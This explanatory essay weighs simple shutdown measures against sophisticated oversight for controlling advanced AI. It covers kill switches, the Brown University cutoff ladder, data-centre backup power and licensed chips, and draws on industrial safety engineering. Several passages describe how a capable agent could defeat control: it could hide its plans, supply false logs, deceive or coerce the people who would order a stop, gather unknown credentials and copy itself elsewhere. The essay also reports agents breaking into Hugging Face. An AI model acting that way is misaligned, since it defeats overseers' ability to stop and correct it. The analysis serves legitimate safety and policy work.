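# Whether controlling advanced AI takes sophisticated oversight or simple measures

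## The question and the two arguments

Controlling an advanced AI system means being able to limit what it does, correct it and stop it. Some people who work on the problem think simple measures are enough, such as having access to the hardware, switching it off and monitoring what the system does. Others think these measures fail against a capable system unless people can also understand and check its work, and that doing so requires far more sophisticated methods.

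Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, collected both views for Scientific American in September 2026. The press and legislators use "kill switch" to mean a shutdown mechanism, which is any device or procedure that halts an AI system. Several American bills of 2026 would require one. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, thought a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thought a company without the right policies had no hope of making it work. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research Institute, considered the metaphor of a single switch reductive because one AI system depends on so many interconnected technologies. A month later, Wintermeier (2026) added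 in *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* that the metaphor obscures the people who must make the decision and answer for it.

These positions are closer than they sound. Vermeer was talking about a company that controls the servers and knows what runs on them. He called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do", though he thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Nobody in the article denies that a person can switch off a known machine or claims that a single measure could stop every copy of a widely distributed model. The dispute is about cases in between, such as the test case in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), in which the firms responsible cannot or will not stop a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware.

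### What there is to switch off

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The largest models run in data centers, buildings full of specialised chips with their own cooling, network lines and, often, backup power. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that turning off a phone therefore does nothing to the model that answers on it. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to produce it.

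An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. This complicates what it means to turn an agent off. If an agent has opened an account or started a program on somebody else's computer, cutting the power to the agent's own server does not close the account or stop the program.

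*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible cutoffs at every level from the physical infrastructure to the software, each with its own owner, who may not be the developer. Within a single level, a cutoff can apply to one chip or a whole data center, or to one network address or the connections among many. Whoever orders a stop has to use what they know about the incident to choose the right cutoff, then find the person who can carry it out.

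Alignment concerns what a system aims at, while control concerns what it is able to do, whatever its aims. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats alignment with the developer's intentions as sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but sufficient safety measures might also keep a misaligned one under control. According to a footnote, what counts as sufficient depends on how capable the system is, and researchers dispute whether any measures suffice for highly capable systems. The two goals can also conflict for a customer, because alignment training may lead a system to refuse a user's instruction.

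Colgan and colleagues use RAND's definition of loss of control, which covers situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They separate it from misuse and ordinary breakdown because, in both of those, the authorities can order an owner to act. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that an AI system could cause enough disruption for people to lose control without anything else gaining it, although the phrase suggests that the machine gains whatever people lose.

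### Simple, cheap, low-tech and robust

A simple measure is a control that one person can fully understand and check, such as a power cut, a locked door, a time limit or an activity log. Sophisticated oversight uses other AI systems or specialised analysis to judge a system's work or inner workings. Monitoring means watching a system's actions, outputs or written reasoning for signs of trouble. It can be simple, as with a log of network connections, or sophisticated, as when a second AI model reads the first one's reasoning.

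A simple measure is not necessarily cheap to use, low-tech or hard to defeat. Disconnecting a data center from the electrical grid is about as simple as a measure can be, but it cuts power to everything in the building. Colgan and colleagues place it last on a ladder of six responses because it is "the least precise and costliest". Unplugging one server is simple, cheap and low-tech, but it won't reliably stop a system that runs on many machines. Scribner (2026) writes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that there is "no single plug to pull".

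Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gave Hall an example of a simple rule that needs advanced technology. Each chip in a data center would have to receive a message every minute to keep running. This is a fail-safe default, a design in which the system stops unless someone actively permits it to continue. Scribner reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed licensed chips in 2024, thought existing versions of such chips would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The think tank also wanted countries to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips carried the mechanism.

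A low-tech measure can also be hard to check. When officials order a building cut off from the internet, each step is just closing a connection. But Colgan and colleagues point out that this requires reaching many private parties and that any missed path is a problem, so no one person can easily check that the job is complete.

Actual practice tends to combine sophisticated oversight with simple measures. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a sophisticated AI monitor to read agents' written reasoning and alert staff to apparent danger. According to Scribner, responders then follow a simple rule that they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

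### The argument for simple measures

President Trump put the case most bluntly in September 2026, when he said that we "always have something to stop them" (quoted by Scribner). The full argument requires five premises.

1. People can reach the hardware on which the system runs.
2. They will notice trouble in time.
3. Someone will order the stop.
4. The system has no reason to resist, or its resistance does not matter.
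5. The system cannot defeat the measure.

If all five hold, people can stop the system by simple means without knowing much about how it works, which is the main attraction. A power cut has the same effect on a well-aligned model as on a badly aligned one, so this approach can be safe before anyone solves alignment. Automatic shutdown has a long precedent. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants routinely use systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Vermeer's point about the physical world also favours humans, who for now control the buildings, cables and power supplies.

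In the premise about resistance, a system has a reason to resist if it would do better at its task by continuing to run, whether or not it has feelings. Researchers call a system corrigible when it does not resist correction or shutdown, and the last premise hardly matters for such a system. A system's motives still matter when it cannot defeat the switch, because it might mislead the person who holds it. The premises about noticing and ordering would then fail even though the switch works.

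A defender of simple measures can answer doubts about any one of them by adding more. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. A single measure then works about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and three entirely separate measures all fail together only about 7 percent of the time. But if all three measures rely on the same people to notice the trouble and order the stop, those two premises count only once, and the chance that nothing works rises to about 21 percent. If those people miss the trouble, every measure fails, however many there are. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

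Some simple measures don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. A one-hour time limit halts an agent when the hour ends, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal has only part of this advantage, because whoever renews the permission needs a reason to withhold it. If renewal becomes routine, the signal will stop the agent only when someone notices that something is wrong.

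### The counter-argument

Both sides of the dispute are older than the systems it concerns. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on BBC radio, Turing (1951) mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way of keeping thinking machines subservient. Turing meant this as a concession, adding that even if we could do it, we should feel greatly humbled as a species, though people sometimes read the remark as an early endorsement of the off switch. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, compares the passage with another broadcast from about the same time, in which Turing expected the machines eventually "to take control". Nine years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular assumption that a machine made by humans must always stay open to human interference. Wiener was thinking of programs that learned to beat their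 own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and warned that when a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The power to change a machine's course is not enough if people lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the brain gets no signals about the position of the limbs.

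Wiener's warning applies even to machines that are not hostile. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In the modern counter-argument, people may also learn of a problem too late, but the machine is working against them.

1. A simple measure works only if people can reach the system, notice the trouble and order the stop, and only if the system does not get round them.
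2. A capable system with a reason to keep running will attack whichever of these conditions is weakest.
3. Noticing is often the weakest, because telling harmful work from useful work requires understanding the work.
4. The more capable the system, the less of its work people can understand in time without help.
5. So simple measures fail against a sufficiently capable system unless people also have sophisticated oversight.

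Colgan and colleagues state the claim about the weakest condition most carefully. Their ladder of responses reaches the power grid only after gentler ones have failed, which can happen because the developer is unwilling to act, is unable to act, has had its own credentials and monitoring turned against it, or cannot get agreement quickly enough that control is gone. All four failures at once would seem very unlikely by chance, but a capable system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order, or by feeding them false reports. The combination is therefore "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". *Can we just pull the plug?* goes further, arguing that a smarter-than-human AI would by default hide its plans until it was too late to respond, and that companies are in any case slow to switch off a source of revenue. Vermeer agrees about the incentives,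 which cast doubt on the premise about ordering the stop even when the AI is entirely passive.

It is less clear how much of this describes existing systems. The scenario in Colgan and colleagues is invented, although they also report signs from testing that agents may be able to escape monitoring. *Can we just pull the plug?* is about a superintelligence, and its conclusion does not automatically apply to a weaker agent that makes clumsy, visible mistakes. Vermeer's confidence in local cutoffs is based on the incidents so far. If the measures that suffice depend on a system's capability, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* says, both sides may be right about different systems.

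The premise that noticing trouble requires understanding can also be challenged, because some trouble shows up in crude signals. A guard with no idea what an agent was computing can still raise the alarm if the log records an outside connection on a machine that should have none. But if an agent assigned to write software puts a subtle flaw in it, the guard would see only a log of an agent writing software. Much of the disagreement is about how much dangerous behaviour resembles the unexpected connection and how much resembles the flaw.

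Sophisticated oversight also has some of the difficulty it is meant to solve. Casper and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations, and that human operators may therefore struggle to understand and verify the oversight system. Defenders of simple measures can fairly count this against sophisticated oversight, since operators can understand a power switch without another system to explain it.

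## What makes a simple safety device reliable

Long before anyone wanted to switch off an AI agent, engineers in older fields worked out why a safeguard should be easy to understand. A safeguard sits idle most of the time, so a defect can go unnoticed for years, until someone needs the safeguard. People can inspect a simple device for such defects and test it cheaply. They can also more easily keep it independent of the process it guards, so that a failure in the process doesn't disable the safeguard.

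### Inspection, testing and independence

In computer security, simple mechanisms are reliable mostly because people can inspect them thoroughly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection into computers, including economy of mechanism, which means keeping the protective part as small and simple as possible. Ordinary use rarely reveals a security hole, because ordinary users don't try forbidden things. Somebody has to find the hole by reading the program line by line or examining the hardware, and they can do this thoroughly only if the protective part is small. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, adds that a simpler design is easier to test.

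Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, makes some faults show up in everyday use. If a computer admits only the people on a list and someone leaves a name off by mistake, a legitimate user can't get in and soon complains. If the computer instead admits everyone except the people on a blocklist, a missing name lets in an intruder, who has no reason to report the mistake. A stop that works by withholding permission, like the keep-alive signal for chips, has the same advantage. When a wire breaks, the machine halts and somebody comes to see why. If the stop is a command sent down the wire, nobody may notice the break until they need to stop the machine in an emergency.

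The red emergency stop button on an industrial machine is reliable because the machine's control program cannot change how it works. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override every other function in every operating mode. The machine must stay stopped until a person resets the button by hand, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

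ISO also requires that a person be able to press the button without first considering what will follow, so designers have to consider it in advance. For example, some machines use a magnet to hold a piece of metal in place while they cut it. Shutting off all power would release the piece, so the standard allows the magnet to stay on. The standard also forbids using the button as a substitute for guards and other safety functions, and it excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

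Refineries and chemical plants use an automatic version called a safety instrumented system. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and a valve shuts when the pressure exceeds it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes guidance for the less critical systems, *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*. It calls for independence between control and safety functions wherever reasonably practicable, so that if the sensor used to control the plant sticks at a normal reading, a separate one can still trigger the valve. The guidance also calls for easy-to-understand diagrams, inspections that would reveal deterioration or unexpected modifications, and periodic tests.

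Testing matters most for these systems, because a valve that has stood open for two years may have stuck. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among 1,120 shutdown valves, it counted 279 dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics had missed. Such failures typically show up during a functional test or when the plant needs the valve.

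Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, wanted his colleagues to try removing or reducing hazards before they added protective devices. He summed up the idea in *Inherently Safer Plants* as "what you don't have, can't leak". Some plants held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid because each pass through the reactor converted only a little of it and the rest went round again. The Flixborough explosion of 1974 drew attention to this. The chemical that leaked at Bhopal ten years later was convenient but not essential to store, and many companies cut their stocks afterwards. Kletz also suggested translucent plastic tanks for non-flammable liquids. The operator can see the level directly, so the plant may not need a gauge that could break.

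Kletz distinguished inherent safety from protection that merely has no moving parts. A water spray may fail to turn on. Fire insulation doesn't need turning on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that doesn't burn needs neither the spray nor the insulation. In the engineers' magazine CEP (2012), Dennis Hendershot describes inherent safety as so fundamental to a design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. There is then no protective device for that hazard to inspect, test or keep independent.

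The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to withhold whatever it doesn't need. If an agent never receives the password to a payment system, nobody has to detect it misusing the password. But Hendershot also points out that the property that makes a material dangerous may also make it useful, as with the flammability of gasoline. Similarly, a coding agent that can't change any code is safe but of little use. People who want the useful property still need safeguards to control the hazard.

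### When safeguards fail together

Industrial plants rarely rely on a single safeguard. If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 cubed).

Now suppose each of the three safeguards fails 1 time in 10, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as a technician who follows the same wrong procedure on all three. The shared cause disables all three 1 time in 100. The other failures, which happen 9 times in 100 for each safeguard, are independent, so the rate at which all three fail together is 0.09 cubed plus 0.01, or about 1 in 93. The three together are then only about nine times as good as one, instead of the hundred times they would be if all their failures were independent.

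Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta. The table shows the same calculation for other values of beta and for a fourth safeguard with the same failure rate.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Three safeguards all fail | Four safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 percent | 1 in 171 | 1 in 197 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 |
| 20 percent | 1 in 49 | 1 in 50 |

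With a tenth of failures shared, a fourth safeguard is hardly worth buying. Halving the shared fraction does much more good.

Common-cause failures seem to make up a larger fraction of failures in real plants than engineers used to assume. Hauge and colleagues suggested values between 11 and 20 percent for the main groups of safety equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the industry's handbook, and concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. The causes of these failures included poor choice of materials, corrosion, and faulty maintenance procedures. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had an excessive share. These percentages don't carry over to AI systems, but they suggest that people who count their safeguards tend to overestimate how much protection those safeguards provide.

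Using different suppliers or programmers does not guarantee independent failures. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs written separately failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the problem is worse when AI models build, defend and test the same software, since models with a common origin share blind spots. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

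A crude rule has some value even beside a much better AI monitor if the two fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should often prefer a safety technique that fails for different reasons than the others in use over one that fails less often but under the same conditions as they do. In tests without an adversary, Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that a fixed list of rules and an AI judge missed the same harmful actions about as often as chance would predict, whereas two AI judges shared many of their misses.

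Engineers already put simple guards over machine-learning systems. In a Simplex architecture, a small, verified safety layer monitors a complex learned component, for example in a self-driving vehicle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that the safety layer can also use information from the learned part of the system and keep its original guarantee, if that information comes from functions whose failures are independent of the one being guarded. Independence matters for activity logs too. A log written by network equipment is evidence about the agent, but a fault in the agent may corrupt a log that the agent writes itself.

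### An adversary as the shared cause

The beta calculation covers accidental failures, not deliberate sabotage. Corrosion may damage three valves at once, but it does so regardless of which valves have been tested or whether an inspector is present.

Suppose a building has three locks, and each night each lock has an independent 1 in 10 chance of being left unlocked. A passer-by who tries the doors once has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in. A burglar who can check every night without attracting attention has about a two in three chance of finding all three unlocked within three years. The locks still fail independently, but the burglar can wait for a night when they all fail. If the burglar can also bribe the person who holds all three keys, the failures would not be independent, and the 1 in 1,000 figure would no longer apply.

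An AI system that works against its safeguards could be a shared cause of failure in both ways. *Safety Cases* (2024) warns that one agent might find a strategy that fools every system watching it, and *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that a capable enough system may learn to manipulate the review process. Failures can also coincide when the AI isn't hostile. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a structured argument by Google DeepMind that a system was safe to deploy, and found its comparison between AI systems and human employees weak, partly because AI systems are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time. Copies of one model, for example, differ from each other much less than employees do.

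Simple measures can be harder for an agent to manipulate than sophisticated oversight. A timer on separate hardware takes no input from the agent except the fact that the agent is running, so nothing the agent says can delay it. A human supervisor or an AI monitor has to read something the agent produced, and could be persuaded by it. But the timer is independent only while the agent can't change its settings or influence the person who sets them. Designers therefore need to know what the agent can influence in each safeguard, including any person, password or report that several safeguards share.

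### What industrial stops take for granted

An emergency stop in a chemical plant relies on three conditions that its designers seldom have to spell out: they know the hazard, they know a state in which the plant is safe, and the process doesn't adapt to the safeguard.

*Discipline guidance*, from the British regulator HSE, says a plant's safety report must show a direct link between a safety instrumented system and the hazard it protects against, so the hazard must be known. Some hazards from an AI agent are specific enough for this, such as an outside connection on a machine that should have none. The link is harder to show for an agent with a broad job, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do wrong. People who don't know the hazard may also pick the wrong cutoff. Blocking a customer's network address may be enough against someone misusing a commercial model, as Feldgoise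 and colleagues note, but an agent that has escaped without the company's knowledge may require several broader cutoffs.

The known safe state is often easier to provide. Switching off an agent in a closed test environment is about as safe as stopping a lathe. But if the agent is halfway through moving a company's payroll records, stopping it might leave neither copy usable. Database engineers can handle that problem well by grouping changes so that the system either completes all of them or undoes all of them, but they can't undo an email that the agent has already sent. ISO also requires that a person be able to press a red emergency stop button without thinking about the consequences, and this becomes harder to promise as more people depend on the agent.

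The third condition may fail altogether for an AI agent. Pressure in a vessel doesn't behave differently because someone has fitted a relief valve, but an agent acts on information about its surroundings, which can include information about its safeguards. This doesn't mean it would have any reason to work against them. If it has no such reason, or can neither learn about a safeguard nor affect it, the industrial comparison holds fairly well.

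So the comparison fits some agents much better than others. An agent that reformats spreadsheets on an isolated machine for an hour meets the first two conditions, and a timer outside its reach may meet the third. An agent that runs for weeks with access to a company's email, code and cloud accounts may meet none of them. Developers can make an agent safer by narrowing its task and access, as Kletz would have wanted, but it can then do less of what they built it to do.

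### Objections from complexity and delay

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that adding safeguards makes a complicated system safe. In *Normal Accidents*, he looks at whether the parts of a system interact in complex or simple ways, and whether they are tightly or loosely coupled. In a complex, tightly coupled system, small failures combine in ways that nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them, so accidents are inevitable. Extra safeguards may create new kinds of accident because they add parts that can interact. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

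The extra parts in a safety system can be people. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that hiring more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11, 2001 attacks might have made the sites less secure, because each new guard is one more person who could help an attacker from the inside.

Defenders of simple measures can accept most of this. Kletz similarly complained that unnecessary complication creates more chances for human error and more equipment that can fail, and he concluded that engineers should remove things. A plug adds much less complexity than an AI monitor, so Perrow's argument counts more heavily against sophisticated oversight. This reply is weaker when there are many simple measures. One person can understand each of them, but perhaps not how twenty, with different owners, will affect one another in an emergency. Chernobyl is also a problem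 for anyone who recommends regular testing. Operators can test most stops while the process is idle, which removes much of the danger, but such a test doesn't show that the stop will work under full load.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a stranger objection in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall and would only make her fall from higher up, so a decent person would refuse to give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises.

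1. A safety failure will occur. (A footnote defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle whose premises lead to the conclusion that people should not provide AI safety measures. They invite readers who dislike this conclusion to say which premise is false. They doubt that better engineering can avoid it, because every safety mechanism has to pass through fallible bottlenecks. Their examples include human implementers and "physical devices to shut down power", so the argument applies to simple measures too.

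They exempt ordinary precautions such as locking the front door, since a lock doesn't help anyone commit more dangerous burglaries. A shutdown mechanism is like the lock if developers would have built the same systems without it, in which case the third premise loses much of its force. But it is like the chalk if it persuades developers or their regulators to go ahead with a system they would otherwise have held back. President Trump's assurance that people always have something to stop AI systems could have that effect.

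The second premise can also be challenged, because a shutdown mechanism can limit damage as well as postpone it. Cappelen and colleagues concede this for handles fixed to the rock, which make a climber less likely to fall but also provide something to grab on the way down. If a switch delays the first failure until the potential damage is five times as great, it still reduces the expected harm as long as it cuts the damage from that failure by more than a factor of five. They would answer that the switch faces the same bottlenecks when people use it to limit damage. That is a good reason to doubt very large reductions, especially against a system far more powerful than today's, but it doesn't show that a modest reduction is impossible.

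The first premise is the hardest to accept as a general claim. A failure that kills 10,000 people may be likely if developers keep building more powerful systems indefinitely, but it is far from certain for a particular agent with a narrow job. Smaller incidents also matter, although the definition doesn't count them as failures. A stop that stays in force until a person resets it gives people a reason to find out what happened while the system is still weak. If they reset it each time without investigating, they gain only a delay, as in the climber's case.

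## Reaching the hardware and cutting the power

The case for simple measures assumes that people can reach the machine. An agent depends on a chain of things that people own, from its account with an AI company to the power line outside a data center, and cutting off any of them might stop it. Cutoffs near the agent interrupt little else, but people have to know exactly what to cut. Those farther away require less knowledge of the agent but interrupt much more of other people's work. Cutting the power line is the best-known option, but it is also one of the least reliable.

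### From the account to the power line

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for the policy research centre CSET, sort the ways to cut off an AI agent by level. The level closest to the agent is its account and credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services. The company that issued a credential can revoke it without disturbing anyone else. This only helps with credentials that people know about, and an agent may collect others as it works.

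The developer can refuse requests from one customer or withdraw the model from everyone, which would interrupt every business that relies on it. OpenAI is trying to automate part of this, and Scribner reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Cutting off access is a convenient way to stop an agent that runs on the developer's own service, because the developer doesn't need to know which machine is handling the agent's requests. It doesn't stop a copy of the model that somebody else is running.

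An internet provider or the data center's operator can block one network address or cut off a whole building. The agent may go on computing, but it can no longer reach anything outside.

The operator can also disconnect a single chip. Large models run on many chips at once, so losing one may halt the copy of the model that was using it. But data centers commonly use software that restarts failed jobs on spare machines, so the operator has to cancel the job as well. Shutting down the whole building avoids this problem but also interrupts every other customer's work. Disconnecting the building from the grid might not work, and if it did, it would interrupt the same customers. The switch also belongs to a utility, which doesn't know what the computers are doing.

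Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how people will verify that a cutoff worked. People can visit a single building to see whether the servers are off, but after revoking an agent's credentials, they can confirm only that the credentials on their list no longer work.

### The Brown University ladder

The table shows the ladder of six responses from Colgan and colleagues, the Brown University team. Some involve a colocation data center, a building where many firms rent space or capacity.

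| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm deploying the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily, or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
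| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

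Escalating a shutdown from the operator to the utility doesn't necessarily make it more effective. An operator inside the building can switch off its backup power too, but a utility can cut only the grid supply.

Colgan and colleagues consider cutting the power in a case short of catastrophe, because in a catastrophe officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins extracting payments, presented as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring doesn't detect any of this because the agent supplies false logs.

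Revoking credentials fails in this example because the agent has created so many that no complete list exists. The developer can't shut the model down either, since the licence gives it no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. If the owner of the building agrees to help, switching off the leased servers is about as easy as unplugging a cable. If not, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, with the grid "at best a weak backstop". The problem is mainly legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), and the delay might give the agent time to copy itself.

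This case is fairly narrow because the agent has to be dangerous enough to justify cutting off a building full of other firms' computers, yet unable to re-establish itself elsewhere before the order takes effect. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge the second condition in a footnote, adding that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. But the business arrangements in the example are ordinary. Firms already license models and rent space in shared data centers, so the developer, the deployer and the owner of the hardware can easily be three different companies.

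### Finding the machine

People can revoke an account without knowing where the agent runs. To disconnect a chip or a building, they have to find it first.

The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. But running a finished model takes far less computing power, so officials who knew every large training site would still miss many places where a licensed or stolen copy could be running. Tracing the damage an agent causes may not lead them to the right place either, because the agent can act through accounts and computers far from the one that runs its model.

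Ordinary business records may help investigators find the hardware. In the Brown example, the firm pays for leased capacity, so an invoice could lead them to the building, though it wouldn't reveal all the agent's accounts. A stolen copy on hardware rented under a false name would be harder to find.

Some researchers want chips to report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that work out their position from satellite signals or cell towers. Both methods require an antenna on the chip, and neither would help much with chips already in use. The paper rates the cell-tower method as medium feasibility, estimates two to four years of development, and warns that it may be hard to make robust enough.

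### Backup power

Even if the authorities find the building and persuade the utility to disconnect it, on-site backup power could keep it running. Colgan and colleagues report that this happened in two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection. Two well-documented disturbances in Northern Virginia, on July 10, 2024 and July 22, 2026, fit this description.

The first began when a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes in its *Incident Review* how automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lowered the voltage for less than a tenth of a second. Many of the data centers had controls that count such dips and typically switch the building to backup power after three in a minute. The building then stays on backup power until a person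 reconnects it to the grid. Around 1,500 megawatts of data center load left the grid, and about 1,260 megawatts of it stayed off for hours.

The second event was the largest of its kind that PJM, the regional grid operator, had ever experienced. A line failed at 7:56 in the morning, and data centers drawing nearly 3,000 megawatts switched to backup power. The switch disturbed the voltage enough to force a second group of data centers off the grid. Demand across PJM's region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, almost 4 percent.

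Very little happened inside the buildings. According to Power Magazine, batteries take over within a fraction of an alternating-current cycle, the generators receive a signal to start, and the facility keeps computing "without dropping a transaction".

Neither event was a direct test of a deliberate cutoff, because nobody was trying to stop a computer. NERC found that in 2024 the data centers' own controls had disconnected them, not the utility's equipment. The events are still good evidence about what would follow a deliberate cutoff, since backup equipment responds to a loss of voltage whatever the cause. A data center designed to keep running when a power line fails would also keep running if a government ordered the utility to cut its power.

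How long a data center can run without grid power depends mostly on fuel. The batteries only need to last until the generators start, and the generators can run for much longer. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, a personal newsletter that cites Virginia's environmental regulator, describes a 2025 substation fire that left data centers on backup power for several days. Officials could try to stop fuel deliveries, but an agent can do a lot in the days before the fuel runs out.

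A person inside the building can do much better by cutting the power between the backup system and the servers. This takes some knowledge of the site, because battery layouts differ. NERC describes centralised designs, in which one large battery system supports several megawatts of equipment, and others with a small battery unit in every rack. An operator can also force the computers to stop by shutting off their cooling.

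Data centers that never use the grid are another problem for the sixth rung. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data center in West Texas with no grid connection, about 30 miles from a similar Microsoft project of roughly 2 gigawatts. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines already power the expansion of SpaceXAI's data centers. At an off-grid site, the useful external cutoff is the gas supply, which involves a different company and probably different rules.

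Existing emergency orders don't help much either. In January 2026 the US Energy Secretary began authorising grid operators to direct large power users, including data centers, to switch to their own backup generators when electricity is short. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that PJM had asked for this authority several times but had not used it. These orders relieve the grid but keep the computers running, whereas an AI emergency would require shutting them down.

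A grid cutoff is safer than its reputation suggests. An official might hesitate for fear of causing a blackout, because sudden disconnections raise the grid's frequency and voltage. But in 2024, PJM lost thousands of megawatts of demand without warning and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. That event involved dozens of facilities, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Disconnecting one building would normally be a much smaller shock, and the operators could prepare for it.

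### Chips that stop without permission

An off switch needs a working connection to the machine when something goes wrong. The alternative is a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) explains that this design would be necessary for chips that governments have lost track of, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. A chip with this design stops when people no longer renew its permission, even if they don't know where it is.

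The paper proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit controls a simple but critical part of the chip's work and has an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. To raise it, the circuit issues a single-use number and the authority sends back a cryptographic licence. The circuit then lets its part of the chip run until the allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control.

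Other proposals limit how much computation a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password for a set number of operations. Once the chip has performed them, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a central authority decide on renewals, so that governments could pause large training runs even on chips already sold. Manufacturers would probably build in such licensing only if a law or treaty required it.

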